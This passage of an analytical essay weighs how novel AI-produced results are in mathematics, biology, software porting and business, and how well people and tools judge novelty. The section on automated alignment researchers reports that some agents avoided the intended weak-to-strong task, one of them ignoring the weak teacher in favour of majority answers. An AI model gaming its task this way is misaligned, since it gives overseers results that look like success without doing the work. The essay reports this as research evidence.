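- knowing enough class field theory to recognise that existing results could supply the fields.

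If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The real share may have been smaller, because people who work on discrete geometry seldom specialise in class field theory. Bloom attributes the AI's success to great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques, which is what people who expect recombination would predict.

Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, goes further. She believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one a month earlier. Nobody can test this, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group before the AI result appeared, so if Wood is right, the model's contribution was largely to attempt something people could already have done.

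The number theorist Arul Shankar gave the model more credit. He identified two changes of perspective in the proof. Erdős kept the field fixed and used more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and changed the field. Shankar said this reversal is familiar in parts of number theory, but letting the field's degree grow is much less common. He called the result a "very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one, and concluded that current models can have original ideas and carry them out.

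Shankar and Bloom disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because an idea can be original even if all its components are old. Malcom McLean's stacked containers were an example. Shankar's description also implies that a specialist could relate each step of the proof to something familiar once it was written. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof because he knew the relevant theory, wrote that he quickly convinced himself that it was correct.

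### Measuring difficulty by hints

Tim Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, proposed a way to make such judgements depend less on hindsight. He measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits (yes-or-no choices) to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits.

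Gowers sketched a sequence of hints for an expert working on the unit distance problem. The first is "look for a counterexample", and the next is to generalise the known construction. Sawin suggested another hint, which was to try fields of increasing degree but use primes of bounded size. He thought this would help a great deal but might not reduce the rest to an exercise.

The more surprising a hint is, the more information it provides. The opening hint provides one bit to someone who thinks a proof and a counterexample are equally likely, and about 4.3 bits to an expert who gives a counterexample a 5% chance. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

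Even so, he guessed that the whole sequence would be fairly short, because experts could look up many of the ideas. He thought Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for a related problem, the number of different distances among n points, would need a considerably longer sequence. Their proof brought several surprising tools into the subject, while the AI counterexample brought in none that was new to geometry as a whole. Bloom similarly wrote that the counterexample introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

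Gowers's formula also implies that a planner gains little from speed alone. Each additional bit of hint doubles the number of attempts needed, so a system that can make a thousand times as many attempts gains only about ten bits. A planner that has learned which ideas are worth trying gains much more, because it can skip most of the sequences. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the model's written reasoning that it explored possible hints less efficiently than people do. He bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not explain away as easier than expected.

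Nobody has yet calculated a hint length for a real proof, and Gowers calls his own estimates wild speculation. The measure also depends on which experts receive the hints. "Use a class field tower" would be a hint of a few bits for Litt, but most geometers would need to read background material to use it.

### What people did with the result

The original AI proof used several primes and had to balance the number of primes against the size of the fields. Sawin saw that one prime was enough. Alon and colleagues also replaced the model's towers with slightly simpler ones and pointed out that a published result on towers with infinitely many splitting primes made the delicate balancing unnecessary. The improved argument is only a few pages long for a reader who knows graduate-level number theory.

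Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques on another of Erdős's problems, disproving a version of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture is that adding the members of a set in pairs, multiplying them in pairs, or both must produce many different results. The version for whole numbers remains open. People could thus build on the combination from May. Sawin also tried to extend the method to the number of distinct distances and to points in three dimensions, and explained why both extensions face serious obstacles.

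### Disputes over earlier work

Wood complained that the May paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. Readers assume that a human author who omits such work didn't know it, but they cannot assume this of a language model trained on most of what mathematicians have published.

The same complaint became much stronger in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten more results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the paper was nearly 250 pages long and that the computing cost about $2,000 in all. OpenAI originally stated in its announcement that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade.

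One result improves the best estimate of how tightly equal balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the paper presented this argument as original. He called this research misconduct.

Another result concerns groups, the algebraic systems that describe symmetry. Mathematicians call a group sofic if they can imitate any finite part of it, as closely as they like, by shuffling a finite set of objects. They had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and the OpenAI paper presents one that isn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first. He and his colleagues then traced the key step to a combination of ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper,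 called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It also corrected the announcement and promised small updates to the paper. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the ideas properly in the paper and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

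The critics were asking for credit, but their evidence also helps show how new the results were. They could name the papers that supplied the crucial ideas, so both results are new combinations with recent, specific precedents. They needed days to find those papers, even though they had the full proofs and a personal interest in the search. If a planner doesn't cite its sources, a recombination of existing ideas can look unprecedented to everyone except the few people whose work it combines.

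### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each.

A mathematician can win the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize by proving any one of four statements. Statements A and B assert that smooth flows last forever, and C and D assert that they can break down. C and D allow an outside force, such as stirring, to act on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved both C and D.

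The outside force lets a mathematician work backwards. They can write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equations and calculate the force it would need. That force normally becomes infinite too, but in OpenAI's solution a vortex narrows, lengthens and speeds up in a way that makes the largest terms in the equations cancel, leaving a smooth force.

This approach had a precedent. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed it. In 2024 they used it to produce a singularity in simpler equations for flow through a porous material, in a paper that *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) cites. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just applied a similar method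 to the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI or its agents knew more about this work than the company admits. OpenAI acknowledges that it began after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, but denies having seen the pair's work before they released it. It first wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI later investigated and concluded that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Even if OpenAI is right, its agents had access to the published papers on forcing through a stored copy of the internet.

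The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. If all of them worked throughout, that is about 100 years of continuous work, a scale of search unlike anything people do. OpenAI's staff guided the agents. They assigned the four statements to different groups, and moved agents over from other problems once about 100 agents had produced a singularity in the Euler equations. They also occasionally had another AI tool collect the most useful findings, which they passed on to the groups.

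Mathematicians mostly believe the proof, because OpenAI also published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. The Clay institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Under its rules, a proof must have been in print for two years and be generally accepted before the institute considers a prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Quanta Magazine wrote in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that the proof would be by far the most important an AI model had found if it survived further scrutiny.

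Experts have found it much harder to say what is new in the proof. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the 166 pages do not separate the important parts from the routine ones. A specialist can therefore recognise the general approach and confirm the result but still be unable to tell whether a technique used along the way is new.

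Other researchers have begun to work through the argument. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) appeared the same month and cites specific sections of OpenAI's manuscript. Its sequel followed in November.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a singularity with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. A key step depends on numerical data that they had not yet released, so nobody else could fully check it at the time.

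### A proof that nobody has read

On the same day, Alpöge claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which would mean that the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their expected frequency.

This is a good test of whether AI can go beyond known components, because an expert had recorded an expectation in advance. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalls that Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems because they are fairly sure a solution will need either a new type of mathematics (a new component) or a new connection between separate areas (a new combination).

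Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary written proof, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

The checking took a day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that a checker has to answer:

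- Does the formal statement at the top of the code match the real problem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it depend on a bug in the part of Lean that does the checking?

On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and the group that supports its shared mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published four days later, says that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking the formal statement. This conflicts with the certification. Maynard put the chance that the proof is correct at 98 or 99%.

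The argument's novelty is much less certain. Alpöge chose the starting point, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that breaks down for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Torres also reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

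This description, which suggests that the argument combines a huge number of parts and modifies one of them, comes largely from Alpöge's four-page note. He says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied, and wrote that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He also expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. If so, the final explanation may contain something nobody has noticed yet, or it may need little more than Stepanov's idea and the substitute for calculus.

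The proof resembles the endgame that John Roycroft could not master, in which a computer could verify every move but nobody could explain the sequence. It also fits the third view, that recombination on a large enough scale produces something people have never had to judge. This is tolerable in mathematics because Lean checks both the parts of a proof and how they all fit together, which it can do only because a proof has no effects outside its own text.

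### Which results people hear about

The record of successes gives a distorted picture of what AI systems can do. Wood pointed out that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI found that result by testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems, but didn't give the number of failures in its announcement. In September, OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and reported a solution to one, though it had moved agents away from the others before they finished.

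Most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas. Litt said that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, whereas AI systems work through entire lists and solve a small portion. A search of that kind will find the problems with short solutions first. Litt knew of only a few famous problems that had been solved by a short, clever argument, and he suspected that AI was about to uncover many more.

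This selection makes recombination look more dominant than it may turn out to be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 open problems can be solved with known components and the other 950 need a new one. A system that solves half of the easier group and one in 500 of the harder group will report 25 solutions that recombine known components and about two that use a new one. A later system that solves all of the easier group and one in 20 of the harder group will report about 50 of each, a change that would be hard to predict from the early results.

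OpenAI's October 2026 release adds many more results but so far little evidence about novelty. It consisted of 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Torres cites a count of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. Specialists will need to compare each manuscript with the literature, as they did with the August results, before anyone can say how many contain a new technique. At the pace of that earlier comparison, checking 377 results would take a long time.

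A test is fairer if it fixes the problems in advance and counts the failures. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, ten questions from their own research, with the answers encrypted so that no model could find them online. OpenAI first thought it had probably solved six, then withdrew one solution after experts found it wrong. Google DeepMind reported that its own system had solved six, in the judgement of most of the experts it consulted. These success rates are much higher than those in the surveys of Erdős problems. But the mathematicians had already answered the questions themselves, so all ten were within reach of known mathematics. The test therefore measures how reliably a system reaches results that people can also reach, not whether it would find a component that people lack.

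## Plans carried out by AI agents in science and engineering

Lean can check a finished proof before anyone relies on it, but people often have to carry out a drug trial or a software project to learn whether it was well planned.

In the cases below, AI systems planned several steps, then carried them out or left the laboratory work to people. A plan and its result can differ in novelty. For example, someone who searches a field with an ordinary metal detector may find a coin from an unknown kingdom. The grades here are for the novelty of the plan, or of the hypothesis where an AI system produced only a hypothesis.

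### Hypotheses for the laboratory

Google's AI co-scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), is a group of agents built on Gemini. One agent writes hypotheses, and others criticise them and compare them in pairs through simulated debates. Each debate changes the ratings of the two hypotheses, much as a chess game changes the ratings of its players, and the system reworks the highest-rated hypotheses. The ratings come from a language model's judgement, not from experiments, so a high rating shows only that a hypothesis is persuasive to the model.

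José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London gave the co-scientist a question they had already answered in work they had not yet published. Some bacteria carry pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, that travel between cells in virus-like particles. A cf-PICI makes the particle's head but takes the tail from a bacteriophage (or phage), a virus that infects bacteria. The tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. Penadés and Costa asked why identical cf-PICIs turn up in different bacterial species. Their experiments had shown that the heads can join tails from different phages, which lets the same DNA enter different hosts. After two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation first among five.

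Press reports compared the system's two days with the laboratory's years of work, but much of that time went into experiments, and the system did none. The researchers also gave the system a large hint, a 2023 paper from the Penadés laboratory whose title already stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread. According to New Scientist, the researchers had believed that the elements took tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and learned later that the heads could also pick up loose tails outside it. The co-scientist may have found the answer because it ignored the supposed restriction. Penadés told the magazine that everything was already published, "but in different bits".

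The hypothesis is therefore a new combination with a very close precedent, but it still shows how a planner can get ahead of experts without knowing anything they don't. The experts had all the relevant facts, but an assumption kept them from combining two of them. They could understand the answer with what they already knew, whereas the medieval listener needed unknown physics to understand the air conditioner. But Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis because he had already done the experiments. He told the BBC that the other four also made sense and that his group had never considered one of them, so a reviewer without his unpublished results would have had five reasonable ideas to test.

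The co-scientist's other laboratory results were more familiar. It suggested existing drugs for liver scarring, and some of them worked in laboratory-grown human tissue. But Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to counter scarring.

Robin, a system that the non-profit FutureHouse presented in 2025, also used results to choose its next steps. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and picked drugs to test. People ran the tests, then Robin analysed the data and suggested a further experiment and more drugs. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribed for glaucoma. Researchers had already suggested related drugs for macular degeneration, so this was at most a new combination.

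### The enzyme search

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. Its most recognisable feature is an array, a row of identical short pieces of DNA separated by varied ones.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that AI agents planned and ran. Anthropic's biologists asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and provided a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it, and agents could open further tasks. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions.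 They recovered about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

The search as a whole followed a known plan. Biologists have long looked for the function of unknown genes by checking which known genes lie beside them, and the agents' brief was to look for such neighbours. They made the discovery when they departed from that plan. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the brief did not mention repeats. A supervising agent sent another to examine the DNA next to an unusual group of the enzymes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, noted that it could see an array of repeats by eye, then counted the repeats, measured the gaps and compared them with known systems.

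The agents' detour also has a precedent. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Osaka found the first known CRISPR array by accident while sequencing a neighbouring gene. The agents made the same kind of accidental discovery, but searched much more DNA. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that AI is good at finding needles in haystacks, where students would get tired or bored, rather than at imaginative breakthroughs. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change in the agents' freedom to judge what was interesting. Both can be right, because the agents chose their own steps but the steps were ordinary.

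The system they found, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. It lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR, and its repeats are 120 to 220 DNA letters apart, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic's scientists, who did all the laboratory work, found that the array produces a set of short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does. TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* reports that Bonnie Berger of MIT said scientists find interesting patterns in sequences quite often and that the bottleneck is working out their function.

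### Who already knew about ART

Anthropic acknowledged from the start that the enzyme itself was already known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company claimed only to be the first to recognise the array and the partner protein.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this within days. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he describes finding the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, unusually large bacteriophages. In 2023, a company he advised filed a patent that covered them. He and his colleagues had identified the arrays more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. They had also analysed the same 2022 experiment on infected bacteria that the agents used as evidence. They had not published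 their work on the arrays, but they had shared it with Claude while drafting manuscripts and doing administrative work, and Mestre had uploaded a draft of his dissertation.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts. Mestre doesn't claim to have proof otherwise. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he finds it more plausible that people contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and have not described their exact prompts. Finkelstein notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the field. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concludes that there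 is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

Coincidence is also quite possible. Mestre said that everyone in the field does more or less the same things, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew about these systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Several groups were apparently searching in the same area, as in the multiple discoveries that Ogburn and Thomas collected.

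The dispute affects who gets credit for the finding more than it affects the plan's grade. If the Copenhagen work reached the model, the agents partly retraced known steps; if it didn't, they used a known method to find something that one group had already seen. In both cases the closest precedent was unpublished. Experts could name earlier papers in the disputes over credit in mathematics, but nobody searching the literature in September 2026 would have found Mestre's arrays. To learn how such a system behaves, a reviewer would have had to ask someone in Copenhagen who knew of the work.

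### Agents that do machine-learning research

In 2026 Anthropic tested nine copies of Claude, which it called automated alignment researchers, on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

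Two human researchers spent seven days on four methods from the literature and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on a new set of mathematics problems but only 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some agents avoided solving the intended problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher.

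The successful methods seem to be adaptations of existing ones rather than inventions. Anthropic's staff gave each agent a different loose starting point, such as giving some training examples more weight or using tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Both approaches were already established. Without such starting points, the agents tended to settle on the same few ideas. The methods probably count as new combinations with some modified components, much like the best submissions in TasteVal. A specialist would have to compare them with earlier work to be sure.

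Other systems both run experiments and write them up. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys developments up to June 2026. One system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours, but fully autonomous systems had not consistently met the standards of major conferences. The survey finds that AI is strongest on structured tasks with an outside check, and weaker on genuinely new ideas and scientific judgement. It also finds that AI systems produce plausible results faster than anyone can verify them.

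Developers now advertise this kind of help as much as breakthroughs. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's view that agents may matter more in the unglamorous work between discoveries. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes its results as saving time and computing expertise, and notes that most recent AI discoveries came from areas where results can be checked relatively quickly. If agents succeed mainly where people already know how to check the results, the record will contain few plans that people could not assess.

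### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

In 2026 AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Rust's compiler rejects many common memory errors. Anthropic had bought the company behind Bun in December 2025.

This is a known plan, since programmers have moved software from one language to another for decades, usually by translating it piece by piece and running the old tests on the new version. The developers of fish, a program for typing commands, proposed in January 2023 to move it from C++ to Rust and released the finished version in February 2025. Fish is a much smaller program than Bun. An experienced reviewer would know the usual faults of such a project, including subtle differences in how the two languages handle numbers or text, and sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler skips some of its normal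 checks.

The old program and its tests also defined the agents' goal. A port has an unusually good specification because it should mostly do what the original does. The agents' speed on this project is therefore weak evidence about how they would design a new program.

Such speed may soon change which projects people attempt. In *AI #193*, the commentator Zvi mentions that Cisco plans to have two people rewrite 98% of its legacy code within two years. This is only a plan so far, but few companies would have considered it when porting code took a large team years.

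Published reports on cyber operations run by AI agents likewise describe tools and techniques that were mostly already known to security specialists.

### Business plans on paper and in practice

Before AI agents could carry out business plans, Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim (2024) compared AI and human plans using data from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition. They concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that the language models of the time could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

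In *The Crowdless Future?*, Léonard Boussioux, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2024) measured the novelty of ideas separately from their value and overall quality. They collected ideas for reusing materials and reducing waste from a human crowd and from people working with GPT-4. Three hundred evaluators each judged 13 of the 234 ideas. They rated the human crowd's ideas as more novel, both on average and when only the most novel ideas were compared, but rated the ideas written with GPT-4 as more valuable and better overall. The ideas written with GPT-4 were better still when each request told the model to make its answer different from its previous ones.

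These results are consistent with the view that AI will be good at recombining existing ideas, but they come from models that are now far out of date. Readers also judged ideas that nobody had carried out, and AI research ideas were no longer rated as more novel than human ones once people had tried them.

How well an idea works in practice depends on more than the idea itself. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it had no clear effect on their results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, but those with weaker businesses did worse. The adviser gave familiar suggestions, and outcomes differed because the owners chose which ones to follow.

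In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, with people to handle the goods. Claude found suppliers and set prices, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In a later trial with newer models, the shop mostly stopped losing money. The better models helped, but Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making Claude check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, which any shopkeeper would recognise.

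### How much the cases can support

| Case | Level of novelty | What people supplied | Main account from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phage-tail hypothesis | New combination | Question, key paper, experiments | Google and Imperial College |
| Liver drugs | Known plan or new combination | Question, experiments | Google and Stanford |
| Robin's eye treatment | New combination | Disease, laboratory work | FutureHouse |
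| Enzyme search | Known plan | Brief, five examples, experiments | Anthropic |
| Alignment agents | New combination, perhaps modified components | Problem, score, starting points | Anthropic |
| Bun port | Known plan | Original program, tests | Bun's developers |

None of the six cases used a new component, but six is a very small sample. Even if 39% of all such cases used one, six independent cases chosen at random would include none about one time in 20. These six were also not chosen at random. Most of the accounts come from the developers, who rarely publish failures, and this may exaggerate novelty. But developers also have reason to choose tasks that the system can finish and people can verify, which would hide novelty.

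People also set all the goals, and usually the general method. An agent that is given a list of enzymes and a database has little opportunity to invent a new kind of biology. If a planner far above human level learned mainly from its own experiments, as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games, these six cases would be a poor guide to its plans.

### Known steps at unfamiliar speed

A plan made entirely of known steps can still have unprecedented effects if the steps are carried out faster or in greater numbers than before. One reason is that more of the work can be finished before anyone reports a problem. Suppose users take five days on average to report a fault in a new version of a program. A two-year port that releases its work as it goes would be less than 1% complete when the first report arrived, while an 11-day port would be 45% complete. If the fault comes from a mistake in the general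 approach, the faster port may already have repeated that mistake in thousands of places.

Repetition can also expose rare faults. If a procedure has worked 3,000 times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A person who uses it ten times will probably never see a failure. At that rate, agents that use it a million times could cause about 1,000 failures of a kind missing from the record. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time, whereas a thousand people would make different ones.

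Shared systems can slow down abruptly as load increases. In a simple model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take random amounts of time, the average time to handle a request, including the wait, is 1 / (μ − λ), where μ is the number of requests the system can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive per second. For a system that can handle 100 requests per second, the average times are as follows.

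| Requests per second | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds |
| 95 | 0.2 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second |
| 101 | No limit, because the queue keeps growing |

Each request may be ordinary, and tests at 50 requests per second would not show what happens at 101. In *AI #195*, Zvi describes a week of cyber incidents in November 2026 in which those responsible for the affected systems mostly denied an attack. They blamed overload from AI traffic, or patches installed in a hurry. Zvi reports the denials with obvious sarcasm, so the incidents are weak evidence of overload, but the explanation is plausible.

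Speed makes a plan riskier when the planner acts faster than the people and systems around it can respond. But an agent that works on a separate copy of a program can make many mistakes without affecting anyone, and one that measures its results quickly can correct an error sooner than a person would.

Financial markets provide a well-documented case from before modern AI. On 6 May 2010, a large American investor used an automatic program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the stock market. American regulators later reported that the sale took 20 minutes, while a previous sale of this size by the same investor had taken more than five hours. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. Other automatic traders rapidly bought and resold the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.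 Share indexes fell by 5 to 6% within minutes, though researchers still dispute how much of the fall this order caused.

Every step was already known, and the investor had even made a sale of the same size before. That earlier sale combined manual trading with several automatic programs and took account of price and time. The fall stopped when an automatic rule paused trading in the contract for five seconds, long before anyone had worked out the cause.

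## How well reviewers recognise known parts and judge new combinations

If superhuman planners mostly recombine known methods, people will already know how each part of a plan behaves. Judging the plan from that knowledge assumes that reviewers will find the relevant precedents and that someone who knows the parts can judge the whole. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though on research proposals and industrial products rather than on plans from superhuman AI.

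### Finding the precedents

In the 2024 experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, reviewers rated AI research ideas as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume copying and search for the originals. Of the documents, 36 were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and the other 14 were examples that two research groups had already published to demonstrate their systems.

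The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without crediting them. A 5 therefore corresponds to a known plan, and a 4 is close to a new combination of known parts.

Gupta and Pruthi checked the high scores by emailing the researchers who wrote the source papers. These researchers confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%), including seven with a 5. Six more documents had high scores that remained unconfirmed because the researchers did not reply. Counting these would bring the total to 36%. The experts considered only two of the 50 completely original.

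One of the published examples was a proposal to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". It matched a 2023 paper in which the same object is called a "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in the 2024 experiment had missed the match, probably because they were rating novelty rather than looking for a source.

Experts who expect copying can also overestimate it. Source authors checked 18 high scores and lowered six of them to a 2 or a 3. But the experts had limited time and may have missed other sources. The new proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the rate of copying may differ today.

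In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o reword 480 published papers as new proposals. Two language models recognised about 89% of the copies when given the source paper. They recognised only 51% and 69% when they had to search an academic database for the source, because they often failed to find it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies it received.

### Old work taken for new, and new work taken for old

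Every proposal in that test was a copy, so a program that called everything a copy would have scored 100%. A useful reviewer has to tell old work from new, because mistaking old work for new means ignoring what people learned when they tried it before, and the opposite mistake means trusting experience that doesn't apply.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured both errors in seven automated novelty checks, most of them taken from AI research systems. They used three main kinds of test proposal:

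- Copies. They reworded 95 recent papers in four ways each, and gave each check the copy with a list of up to 20 papers that included the source.
- Later-published ideas. These were 400 AI-generated ideas with no precedent on the list, each containing at least one contribution that researchers went on to publish.
- Hybrids. They took 100 of the later-published ideas and added one contribution from an earlier paper. A good check should keep the proposal and name that paper.

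They also tested ClaimNov, a method of their own.

| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected | Hybrids kept (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 96.0% | 0 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 98.5% | 2 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 51.8% | 18 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 39.2% | 29 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 3.8% | 76 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0.0% | 100 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0.0% | 100 |
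| ClaimNov | 367 | 1.5% | 91 |

Most of the existing checks either let many copies through or rejected many new ideas. Four rejected nearly all the copies but also at least 39% of the new ideas. AutoResearchClaw and ScholarEval kept every new idea because they rejected very little. Of the existing checks, only CoI-Agent did well on both copies and new ideas, and it kept 76 hybrids, while ClaimNov kept 91.

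ClaimNov works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the proposal into one to four claims.
2. A search finds the most similar claims in earlier papers.
3. The model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, on a scale of 1 to 5.
4. A stronger model reads all these comparisons and judges the proposal as a whole.

The comparisons cut the share of later-published ideas that the stronger model wrongly rejected from 11.8%, when it saw only the summaries of similar papers, to 1.5%. But when Liu and colleagues removed the final step and rejected any proposal with even one central claim already covered, the error rose to 56.8%. Splitting a proposal into parts helped only when a later step judged the parts together.

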